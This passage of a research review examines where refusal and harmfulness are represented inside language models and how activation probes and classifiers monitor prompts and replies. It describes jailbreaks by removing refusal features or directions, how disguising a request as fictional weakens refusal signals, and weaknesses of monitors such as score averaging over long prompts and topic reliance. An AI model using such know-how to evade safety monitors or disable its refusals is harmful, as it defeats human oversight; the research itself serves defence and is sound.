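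The same study also used the size of the cliff to choose training examples. Training on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, reduced harmful answers on one benchmark from 32.0% to 5.0% in the distilled Llama model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the distilled Qwen model. The comparison did not include models trained on 700 randomly chosen examples. Other small training sets can also work well, so it is unclear how much choosing examples by cliff size helped.

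### The first reasoning token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the loss of refusal at the start of the reasoning trace rather than the end. They compared three distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families, scoring the activations of both along shared refusal directions. The two models in each pair had fairly similar scores while reading a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's score dropped while the ordinary model's stayed high.

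The change is the increase in the gap between the two models' scores from before this point to after it, divided by the average absolute value of the four scores. For example, if the scores go from 4 and 3 to 5 and −1, the gap grows from 1 to 6 and the average absolute value is 3.25, so the change is about 154%. Over 100 harmful prompts, the average change was 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and only 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

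The drop may come from how the researchers found their directions. They looked for attention heads that influence whether the ordinary model begins its answer with "I" or "Sure". An ordinary model's refusal typically starts with "I'm sorry", while a reasoning model starts its trace with "Okay" or "Alright". Scores that partly measure how close a model is to saying "I" will therefore differ between the two models at that token, regardless of whether each eventually refuses.

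Yang and colleagues' results support this explanation. Nearly all the traces they sampled began with an affirmative word, including those that ended in refusal. In the late layers, words such as "Sorry" became less likely whether or not the trace ended in refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model also showed a drop on harmless prompts. The fall in the average score is therefore weak evidence of which requests the model will refuse. It is also compatible with Ri and colleagues' finding that a probe can predict the outcome from the first token, since prompts can still differ from one another after the average has fallen.

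The first token is still an effective place to intervene. Starting the trace with the word "Safety" reduced unsafe answers from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model. An added word stays in the text, so it can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Adding the refusal direction at that one token, without changing the text, reduced the rates to 15.0% and 7.4%, respectively. This shows that a stronger refusal signal there would make the models safer, but it doesn't show that the natural drop made them unsafe.

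The researchers then trained a single artificial token, SafeToken, to do the same job. Placing it at the end of the prompt, just before the trace, reduced unsafe answers to 4.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The over-refusal score on XSTest rose from 13.2 to 37.2 in the first model and from 5.2 to 11.6 in the second. A token trained with the same settings for the beginning of the prompt made unsafe answers more common than using no token at all. These settings may have suited one position better than the other, but the difference is large: in the 8-billion-parameter model, 41.9% of answers were unsafe with the token at the beginning, compared with 2.2% at the end. Even in models that can reason at length before answering, a change at the end of the prompt can largely determine whether they refuse.

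## Individual refusal features followed token by token

Sparse autoencoders can separate the topic, refusal and wording that a single refusal direction mixes together, and they let researchers see which features are active at each token. In the models studied so far, features for dangerous subjects activate on the words of the request, and features tied to refusal are strongest on the template tokens after it. The more limited evidence from the response suggests that some refusal features closely follow the wording of the reply. The one study that removed features one at a time found none that alone controls whether the model refuses.

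### How to find a refusal feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation $h$ as

$$h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \epsilon,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature fires at this token, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. In the SAE that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used, 50 of 32,768 features fire at a time.

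A search for refusal features usually goes like this:

1. Choose the tokens to read, such as the last template token or the whole prompt.
2. Rank the features, either by how much more they fire on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or by their estimated effect on the model's output.
3. Change the top features while the model runs, and see whether it still refuses.

Researchers usually multiply the strength $z_i$ of each chosen feature by a constant $c$, which gives $h' = h + (c-1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$ for a set of features $S$. Setting $c = 0$ removes the features, which *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) calls zero-ablation. A negative $c$ reverses their contribution. For example, if a feature has strength 2 and $c = -3$, its new strength is −6, three times as large in the opposite direction.

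Rerunning the model to measure every feature's effect would take far too long, so researchers use gradients to rank features by estimated effect. Let $m$ be a measure of refusal, such as the activation's component along the refusal direction at the last template token. The gradient of $m$ with respect to an earlier activation gives a rough estimate of how much each feature there contributes to $m$. If one unit of a feature raises $m$ by 0.2 and the feature fires with strength 5, removing it should lower $m$ by about 1.

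This kind of search can find features upstream of refusal that don't resemble the refusal direction. For a question about growing bacteria, it might find a feature for infectious disease. Researchers can then add that feature at the prompt tokens only. If the model starts to refuse, the feature must have changed how it processed the request, since nothing altered the response activations directly. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) credit earlier work with tracing features for harm directly upstream of the refusal direction.

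### The choice of tokens changes the ranking

Suppose a ten-token prompt asks how to make a bomb, and two features fire as follows, with zeros at all the other prompt tokens.

| Feature | At "bomb" | At the last template token | At "sorry" in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal wording | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The weapons feature has a higher average activation over the prompt than the refusal feature (0.7 versus 0.4). The refusal feature is higher at the last template token (4 versus 1) and in the reply.

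Real models partly fit this picture. Yeo and colleagues found a feature for risky behaviour that fired on the word "overdosing", while the refusal features peaked on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. They also ranked features by the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts. The features picked using average activation over the prompt affected refusal much less than those picked using maximum activation.

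*Refusal-Gated Decoding* has the clearest evidence on what happens after the prompt. The researchers ranked features of Qwen2.5-7B at the last prompt token by comparing prompts that led to a refusal with prompts that didn't, and took the top feature at each of three layers. Two of them stayed active in the reply. The third, at layer 23, fired in only about 8% of the replies to harmful prompts during the first 16 tokens, so a search among response tokens would probably have missed it.

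The other two features appeared to change meaning between the end of the prompt and the reply. A language model described each feature from examples of where it fired. It described the layer-27 feature as a request for harmful or abusive content when the examples came from the end of the prompt. When they came from the reply, it described the feature as safety framing or refusal-style wording, so either description alone would have been misleading.

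None of these studies used the same SAE to rank features separately on instruction, template and response tokens. It is reasonable to expect that wording features would dominate a ranking made on response tokens, but these studies did not test this.

### From harmful words to the template tokens

Yeo and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer they kept the ten features most similar to the refusal direction, then used gradients to pick the 20 with the largest estimated effect on whether the reply begins with "I". Without the similarity filter, the search in Gemma returned features for creativity and programming syntax. They acknowledge that the filter makes the result depend on how good the original refusal direction was.

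They then repeated the search for seven kinds of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. They called the features found for every kind refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest harm features. Reversing the refusal features led to more harmful answers than reversing the harm features did. But the labels are based on overlap between the kinds of request, so a general feature for danger would also count as a refusal feature. The automatic descriptions don't resolve this ambiguity. One of Llama's refusal features is described as "references to advertising and promotional content".

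To test whether the harm features drive the refusal features, the researchers next reversed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the closing template tokens. As a control, they reversed 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

| Measure | Gemma, harm features | Gemma, random | Llama, harm features | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features | 48% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
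| Drop in the probability of "I" | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that representations of harm feed the refusal signal before the model has written anything. The control is weaker than its size suggests, because multiplying an inactive feature by −3 changes nothing, and most random features are inactive on any given prompt. Features that fire as strongly as the harm features on the same tokens would have been a better comparison. The researchers also changed the harm features at every token, including the template tokens, so the result doesn't prove that the influence starts at the harmful word.

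Yeo and colleagues also deleted the closing template tokens. Refusal feature activations and refusals both fell sharply, but after a closer look they attributed the drop in refusals to the unfamiliar format. This explanation weakens the evidence from a similar observation that led Zhao and colleagues to suspect the template tokens, although the refusal features do peak at those tokens.

Disguising a harmful request weakened the refusal features more than the harm features. The researchers took disguised requests that the models had answered, had GPT-4o rewrite them in openly harmful language, and kept the pairs where the model refused the open version. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker for the disguised version and the harm features only 10% weaker. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features 49% weaker, and most of the loss in harm features occurred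 at the final template tokens. Llama's results therefore fit the account in which harm stays detectable after refusal fails, and Gemma's fit it less well.

In one Gemma example, appending the word "fictional" to a harmful request made the refusal features' activations drop suddenly. Reversing the harm features after that made little further difference, as if the word had already cut off their influence.

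Finally, the researchers trained a probe on the refusal features alone and compared it with an ordinary probe on the whole activation. They tested both on disguised harmful requests that Llama had answered, which they labeled harmless because the model had treated them as harmless. The feature probe scored 66% and the ordinary probe 3%. The ordinary probe called the other 97% harmful, which is what a monitor for harmful requests should do. The result shows that these features track what the model is about to do rather than whether a request is harmful.

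### Features shared by different kinds of refusal

Models also decline incomplete requests and requests for things they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of such refusals, mainly in Gemma-2-9B and a Llama 3 model. They used activations from only the token just before the response. For each category, they counted how often each feature fired on prompts the model had refused and on harmless prompts it had answered. They then averaged the directions of the ten features with the largest difference to make a steering vector.

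All 11 vectors had much the same effect. On a test set built so that Gemma refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, the strongest setting raised refusal rates to between 71% and 100% for harmful prompts and between 65% and 100% for harmless ones. The trade-off between right and wrong refusals kept the same shape whether the researchers added the vectors to the prompt only, the generated tokens only, or both, although more frequent additions needed less strength. Features found at the end of the prompt can therefore push a model towards refusal when added to either the prompt or the response, so this effect is weak evidence of where the model normally uses them.

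Joad and colleagues attribute the similarity to a core of shared features. At each of three layers, they listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each of the 11 categories, and found that 878 to 893 features appeared in all 11 lists.

That overlap may be partly an artefact. Few features fire at any one token, so a list of 1,000 could include many with a difference of zero, and sorting may put the same inactive features at the end of every list. Ten of the 11 categories also shared one pool of harmless prompts, which makes their rankings more alike. Overlap among the ten features used for steering would be more convincing.

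The labels varied with the data, as they did in Qwen2.5. Feature 7137 was labelled "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on requests the model couldn't carry out. Either the feature represents something more general, perhaps that the model can't comply with the request, or the labelling method describes whatever prompts it is given.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) investigated where such features come from. They trained an SAE on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, then ranked its features by how much more they fired on harmful prompts, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. A combination of the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Yet removing that combination cut the share of safe replies to harmful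 requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the best combination from the base model's list cut the share only to about 70%.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that safety training changes when existing features fire and doesn't need to create new ones. However, base models have no chat template, so they read activations at a line break in the base model and at the last template token in the chat model, which may explain part of the difference between the two lists.

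### Features and directions at equal size

Luo, Liang and Xuan (July 2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested whether changing a few features is more precise than adding a whole direction. They compared removing SAE features with steering along an ordinary refusal direction, at the same relative change to the activations. They derived the direction by contrasting prompts that a model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, which should cancel out much of the harmfulness. They counted a jailbreak only if the reply was both unsafe and coherent.

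In Gemma-2-9B, steering with the direction at layer 20 alone produced more jailbreaks than removing the features at that layer. Removing the features produced 7 to 10 percentage points more jailbreaks than steering with the direction at every layer, but steering at every layer divides the same total change among the layers, so each one changes less.

| Relative change | Features removed | Jailbreaks, features removed | Jailbreaks, direction at the same layer | Jailbreaks, direction limited to the features' span |
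|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.16 | 400 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| about 0.20 | 800 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| about 0.31 | 1,600 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The last column uses only the part of the direction that the chosen features could express, and the direction still did at least as well. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, features beat the direction by a wide margin, but the researchers compared them only with steering at every layer, so those results could shrink or reverse too. It is therefore odd that the paper still calls feature removal the more surgical way to remove a behaviour.

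Removing 400 or more features is also a much broader intervention than removing a single one. When Luo and colleagues removed the top features one at a time, removing the most refusal-aligned feature raised the jailbreak rate to at most 4%, and the average effect was below 0.2%.

The other controls show that removing features can have side effects. Removing 1,600 random features caused almost no jailbreaks but cut accuracy on school maths in Gemma-2-9B from 70% to 38%. When 1,600 refusal-aligned features were removed from Gemma-2-2B, one safety classifier counted 47.7% of replies as jailbreaks, while a classifier that checks whether the reply carries out the request counted 0.8%. Yeo and colleagues and Galichin and colleagues both worked with Gemma-2-2B, but they used the stricter kind of classifier, so this particular problem should affect their results less.

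### When refusal words become the leading prediction

The logit lens shows which word a model would predict if its computation stopped at a given layer, by applying the model's final output step to an activation from that layer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used it on 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model. All 17 began "I'm sorry, but I", so the researchers could track the model's prediction of "sorry" before it wrote the word.

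"Sorry" was the top prediction in none of the 17 replies at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all of them by layer 23. The word that states the refusal, such as "cannot", was the top prediction in 10 replies at layer 22 and in 15 at the last layer. These words emerge roughly four-fifths of the way through the network, which supports Arditi and colleagues' decision to ignore the last fifth of the layers when looking for a refusal direction.

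The same study found that a linear classifier at the last prompt token predicted refusals under greedy decoding with an AUC of at least 0.992 in seven models. It concludes that the refusal comes before its wording. This is plausible, but the classifier's accuracy could come partly from telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The layer numbers add little support because the lens detects only information already in the form of an output word, and "sorry" is easy to predict once a model has written "I'm" in reply to a harmful request. The researchers acknowledge that the readings don't locate a decision to refuse.

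### Refusal features at high temperature

To see why models refuse somewhat less at higher temperatures, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tracked its two remaining features over the first four tokens of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to 100 harmful prompts, with eight sampled replies per prompt. The table gives the share of those token positions where each feature was active.

| Feature | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
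|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19 | 32.7% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Layer 27 | 48.7% | 41.4% | 35.5% |

The drop was specific to refusal features. Between temperatures 1 and 2, the median refusal feature lost 3.9 percentage points, while the median control feature, matched for how often it fired, gained 0.3.

Temperature only affects the choice of each token after the model has computed its activations, so raising it does not itself weaken refusal inside the model. For prompts that the model normally refused with a standard opening, 57% of the samples at temperature 2 repeated the first four tokens of the normal refusal, so their activations matched as well. The whole drop in activation came from the other 43%, where sampling had picked different tokens.

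Some of those replies were still refusals. In 19% of the samples, the reply began with a recognised refusal phrase other than the usual one. The layer-27 feature was active at only 26.3% of positions in these replies, compared with 56.1% in replies with the usual opening. The feature therefore responds largely to the model's usual refusal phrase.

The replies changed in the same way. Over a larger set of harmful prompts that the model normally refused, the share of replies with standard refusal phrases fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2. Coherent replies that didn't refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the change was in how the model refused, so measuring refusal by this feature would overestimate how much refusal had declined.

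### Firing and causing

The layer-27 feature fires strongly during refusals, but it might only detect the words "I'm sorry" rather than help cause the refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that most of the features that make up a refusal direction marked the style of a refusal. Only one produced the opening word, and the direction's causal effect came through that word.

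To show that a feature helps cause refusal, a researcher would have to remove it and let the model write a full reply. As with a whole direction, removing the feature before the first refusing word tests whether it helps start the refusal, and removing it only afterwards tests whether it helps sustain one. The researcher should compare the effect with that of removing other features that fire equally strongly at the same tokens.

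A further test would separate refusal from its usual phrase. The researcher could stop the model from writing "sorry" without intervening on the feature. If the feature is inactive when the model declines in other words, it tracks the phrase rather than refusal.

A negative result is harder to interpret because other features may compensate for the removed one. Joad and colleagues cite work on refusal features that stay dormant until something suppresses earlier ones. Such features could explain why removing single features had so little effect in Luo and colleagues' experiment, even if some of the removed features normally contribute to refusal.

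### Refusal in diffusion models

An autoregressive model writes from left to right, so the first words of its reply are also the first it generates. A diffusion language model starts with a masked reply, predicts a word for every masked position at each step, and keeps some of those predictions, so it can fill positions in any order. Researchers can therefore use diffusion models to study whether refusal depends on the words generated first or on the words that come first in the text.

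In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. When the models refused, "sorry" and "can't" typically became leading predictions near the start of the reply within the first 8% of steps. The researchers then fixed either a refusal or "Sure, here are the following steps:" in the reply before the first step and varied the phrase's position. The table shows the share of unsafe replies to harmful prompts.

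| Model | Phrase | No phrase | Phrase at the start of the reply | Phrase three-quarters of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 41.9% |
| Dream, base | refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA, chat | compliance | 1.3% | 93.9% | 29.7% |
| Dream, chat | compliance | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that words fixed early in the process shape safety wherever they appear. That holds for LLaDA, but in Dream, placing the phrase late removed most of the effect. The phrase was also present from the first step in every case, so this experiment can't show that timing matters.

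Another experiment varied the timing. If "sorry" or "can't" was the leading prediction at some position at a chosen step, the researchers fixed that word in place. Otherwise, they left the reply unchanged. In the base models, this made replies safer at the earliest steps and had little effect after step 8. Later steps may look less important simply because fewer replies were changed.

Refusal words appeared among the predictions at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, but the model fixed one in place in only 4.1% of them. Since the same signal appeared in every safe reply, its presence is almost useless for predicting the outcome. Its duration is more informative, averaging 7.4 steps in unsafe replies and 21.3 in safe ones. Wang and colleagues used this difference to build a decoding method that fixes refusal words in place early if they persist, which reduced successful attacks on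 both models.

These measurements come from predicted words, so they could miss a refusal signal that never appears in those words. In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues tracked an internal signal from step to step. They describe harmful replies with an "incomplete internal recovery" that isn't visible in the text. They also found that the sampling method affects safety independently of what the model has learned, so conclusions about the best token to read in a left-to-right model may not carry over to a diffusion model.

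## Monitors that read the prompt, the response or both

Whether a safety monitor reads the prompt, the reply or both affects when it can step in as well as how accurate it is. Anthropic and Reflection AI have built monitors that score both, while Google DeepMind's published work covers prompts only. In the one large test that scored prompts and replies separately, harmful prompts were somewhat easier to detect than harmful replies.

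### Acting early or waiting for evidence

A prompt monitor can stop a conversation before the model writes anything, but it has to predict from the request whether the reply will be harmful. A response monitor reads the reply as the model writes it, so some harmful text may already have reached the user by the time the monitor flags it.

To compare the two monitors, suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each harmful one would produce a 600-token reply. The prompt monitor catches 80% of the harmful conversations, while the response monitor catches 90%, but only after the model has generated 60 tokens. Both wrongly flag 1% of benign conversations.

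| Invented example | Prompt monitor | Response monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 800 | 900 |
| Benign conversations flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Tokens released in each caught conversation | 0 | 60 |
| Harmful tokens released in total | 120,000 | 114,000 |

The response monitor catches 100 more harmful conversations than the prompt monitor, but the two release almost the same amount of harmful text. If the response monitor needed 67 tokens to react instead of 60, it would release slightly more than the prompt monitor. This count assumes that all tokens are equally dangerous, so it overstates the harm the response monitor lets through if the first 60 tokens are an introduction and understates it if they contain the whole answer.

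Using both monitors would help if they made different mistakes. If the response monitor caught half of the 200 conversations that the prompt monitor missed, the total released would fall to 66,000 tokens. But the number of benign conversations flagged could rise to almost 20,000.

In either case, more than nine in ten flags are wrong, because benign traffic is so much more common than harmful traffic. Large services therefore usually send flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate check instead of refusing them straight away.

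A service can also hold text back until the monitor has scored it. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested this with Iris Cyber Probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of Reflection AI's Beam model at every token. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing a processor with the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and total output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. But when evidence takes 60 tokens to build up, holding each token until its own score arrives isn't enough, and the service would have to hold back all 60.

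Other streaming detectors handle the delay differently. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a separate monitor that follows the reply and stops it after a chosen number of harmful tokens. Raising that number should reduce false alarms but let more text through. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads activations during generation and is meant to react before the harm is explicit. This monitor increased Qwen3-8B's average response time by 2.34% on 63 harmful prompts.

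### SafeSwitch

SafeSwitch, which Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, introduced, uses both positions and gives each a different job. One small neural network estimates whether the request is unsafe, and another estimates whether the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies the two:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{unsafe request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}.$$

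SafeSwitch multiplies the probability that a request is unsafe by the probability that the model will comply. If the result is above 0.5, it switches on a "refusal head", a set of extra weights in the model's final output step that makes the model more likely to refuse with an explanation. For example, if a request is 90% likely to be unsafe and the model is 30% likely to comply, the result is 0.27 and the refusal head stays off. If the model is 80% likely to comply, the result is 0.72 and the refusal head switches on.

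Two-stage probes on the last few layers of Llama-3.1-8B predicted unsafe replies with an F1 score above 85% at the last prompt token. A single probe that predicted unsafe replies directly did at least 4% worse. The two-stage probes' F1 score rose above 90% after the model had generated three tokens.

Using those tokens improved the compliance probe but made the unsafe-request probe much worse. SafeSwitch therefore estimates harm from the prompt and compliance from the start of the reply. Han and colleagues' explanation is that the request alone determines whether it is harmful, so generated tokens only add noise. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the request and refusal is clearer later.

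Three tokens are enough for a model to write "I'm sorry", which makes the gain in predicting compliance less surprising. Using five tokens instead of three changed SafeSwitch's results only slightly, and made some of them worse.

The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour. SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM contain harmful requests, and the last column is a score for harmless requests that look harmful.

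| Method | SORRY-Bench requests answered | TrustLLM requests answered | Harmless requests (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 19.2% | 73.5 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 49.4% | 10.4% | 63.5 |
| Refusal head always on | 2.3% | 4.5% | 36.5 |
| SafeSwitch | 6.6% | 7.6% | 62.5 |

The probes are useful, since selectively switching on the refusal head kept most of the safety gain and did much less damage to harmless requests than leaving it on all the time. Han and colleagues report that SafeSwitch cut harmful outputs by more than 80%. It did so on SORRY-Bench in all four models they tested, but on TrustLLM the reduction was between 61% and 74%.

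The refusal head was trained on requests from the same two benchmarks, TrustLLM and SORRY-Bench. When the researchers trained it on TrustLLM alone, the Llama model answered 29.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 6.6% after training on both. This experiment varied the refusal head's training data but not the probes', so it provides little evidence about how well the probes handle unfamiliar requests.

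The probes were least accurate for environmental crimes, financial advice and the promotion of religion. They generally did worse on the kinds of request the model was more willing to answer. Their false alarms included questions about historical events, questions about games and films involving battle or crime, and sensitive words in ordinary situations. One would expect probes that rely partly on topic to make these errors, missing harm in subjects that sound mild and reporting it in subjects that sound violent.

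### Monitors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first published system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check prompts and replies. This added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Probes need far less compute because they reuse activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

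*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every token of the exchange, using activations from all the model's layers together. If the score passes a threshold, a language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

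The researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe flagged.

Training a probe to score every token raises a problem, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening, but only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's training error by

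$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\tau = 1$, a token scoring −3 and a token scoring 3 get weights of about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score without penalty and wait for the harm to appear.

This makes sense for a monitor that can interrupt at any time. But a low early score doesn't show that the activations at that point lacked information about what came later, because the training did little to reward predicting it.

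Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether it helps to read a reply together with its prompt, using language-model classifiers before they added probes. One system had a classifier for prompts and another for replies alone, while the other system had a single classifier that read the prompt and then the reply. People paid to break the safeguards found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the combined one, about half the rate.

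The difference could easily be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about 4.2 weaknesses on average, and would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The combined system also used a larger model to check replies, cost about 50% more and guarded a different version of Claude. Both systems read the replies, so the test didn't measure how prompt-only monitoring would have done. It is still reasonable to expect context to help, because the meaning of a reply often depends on the question.

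In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied only prompts, including conversations with several turns. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The researchers note that they did not investigate flagging a reply partway through, so their choice of prompts isn't evidence that prompts work better than responses.

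According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company also uses activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors its internal use of AI.

### Pooling scores over a long exchange

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for combining the scores, and that rule can matter more than the position. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 harmless tokens that each score −1 and a 100-token harmful request whose tokens each score 5. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, while the maximum is 5, which is easy to detect. But a single token wrongly given a high score also raises the maximum. If each harmless token had a one in 10 million chance of a high score, independently of the others, about 9% of harmless prompts of this length would trigger an alarm.

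Kramár and colleagues found both problems in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The probes were trained only on short prompts, except in the last row of the table.

| How the probe combines scores | Harmful long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.4% | 7.8% |
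| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The 10-token version was a good compromise, and the researchers chose it for further tests. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute.

A prompt probe that averages could therefore perform worse than a response probe that takes the maximum, even if the prompt's activations were just as informative.

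Pooling also affects how much a probe relies on individual words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that streaming probes raised false alarms on harmless expert discussions that used biology or chemistry terms. Adding more harmless scientific text to the training data had not solved this. They therefore averaged the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, and penalised uneven scores in harmless exchanges. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, this method caught 35.55% more harmful ones than strong earlier methods.

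He and colleagues argue that requiring several windows to agree makes the probe detect intent instead of isolated words. But the windows overlap, with a new one ending at every token, so a single token belongs to up to 16 of them, and one very high score could raise all of the top eight. The penalty on uneven scores may account for much of the improvement in detection. The improvement is useful either way, but it doesn't show that the probe has stopped relying on vocabulary.

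### Requests and replies scored separately

Alfano and colleagues come closest to directly comparing positions in a realistic monitor. They tested on 6,282 conversations in which a model could use tools, for example to run commands. They divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and a language model labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless. Iris Cyber Probe keeps a running memory, so its score for a reply can reflect everything before it.

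The table shows how many harmful chunks each monitor caught. The researchers set the thresholds to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

| Monitor | Requests, 5% setting | Model's help, 5% setting | Requests, 1% setting | Model's help, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 94.7% | 92.4% | 71.4% | 62.3% |
| Probe without memory | 84.8% | 82.7% | 58.1% | 46.9% |
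| Kimi K3, reading text | 84.9% | 67.5% | 40.9% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, reading text | 80.4% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 29.2% |

Every monitor in the table caught a larger share of harmful requests than of harmful help. This is evidence against the idea that harm is generally easier to detect during generation, at least for cyberattacks. A request usually states its purpose, whereas a single command may look like routine administration.

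The gap was much larger for the monitors that read text, so activations may be especially useful for judging the model's own actions. However, the probes were trained on more than a million labelled chunks, while the text monitors were general-purpose models following a written policy. Training a text classifier on the same chunks would show how much of the difference comes from the activations.

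At the 5% setting, the probe's first alarm came within the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful conversations, before it in 10%, and after it in 28%. The probe raised no alarm in the remaining 6%. An early alarm may mean that the probe detected signs of harm before the harm appeared, but it may also be a false alarm that happened to occur in a harmful conversation.

In another test, the researchers replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted an attack as blocked if the probe raised an alarm by the end of the reply. Most of the alarms came before the answer began.

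### Topic, harm and location

If a monitor performs well in practice, the activations it reads contain enough information to separate harmful from ordinary traffic, but that information could be about the topic. Requests for help with nerve agents are rare in ordinary use, so a probe that detected only the topic would catch most harmful requests and raise few false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has deliberately used a topic classifier as a first filter for biology. Their own probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, which suggests that it relied more on topic.

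Response probes can also depend on superficial features. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that one such probe reacted to particular opening words rather than to a commitment to produce harmful content.

A monitor can identify harmful conversations very well without showing where in them the harm occurs. Alfano and colleagues trained the same probe twice, once with a label for each chunk and once with a single label for the whole conversation. The table gives a version of the AUC that counts only thresholds flagging at most 10% of harmless examples.

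| Training labels | Finding harmful conversations | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.863 |
| One per conversation | 0.958 | 0.641 | 0.614 |

The version with one label per conversation was slightly better at finding harmful conversations but much worse at finding the harmful parts. Its scores at each token would give a misleading picture of where the model represents harm.

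Training on chunks didn't fully solve this. At the 5% setting, Iris Cyber Probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. A high score may carry over from one part of a conversation to the next, or the probe may respond to the shared subject. But when the researchers looked at the flagged chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. Until people relabel those chunks, it will be hard to tell how much of the signal in a reply comes from the reply itself.
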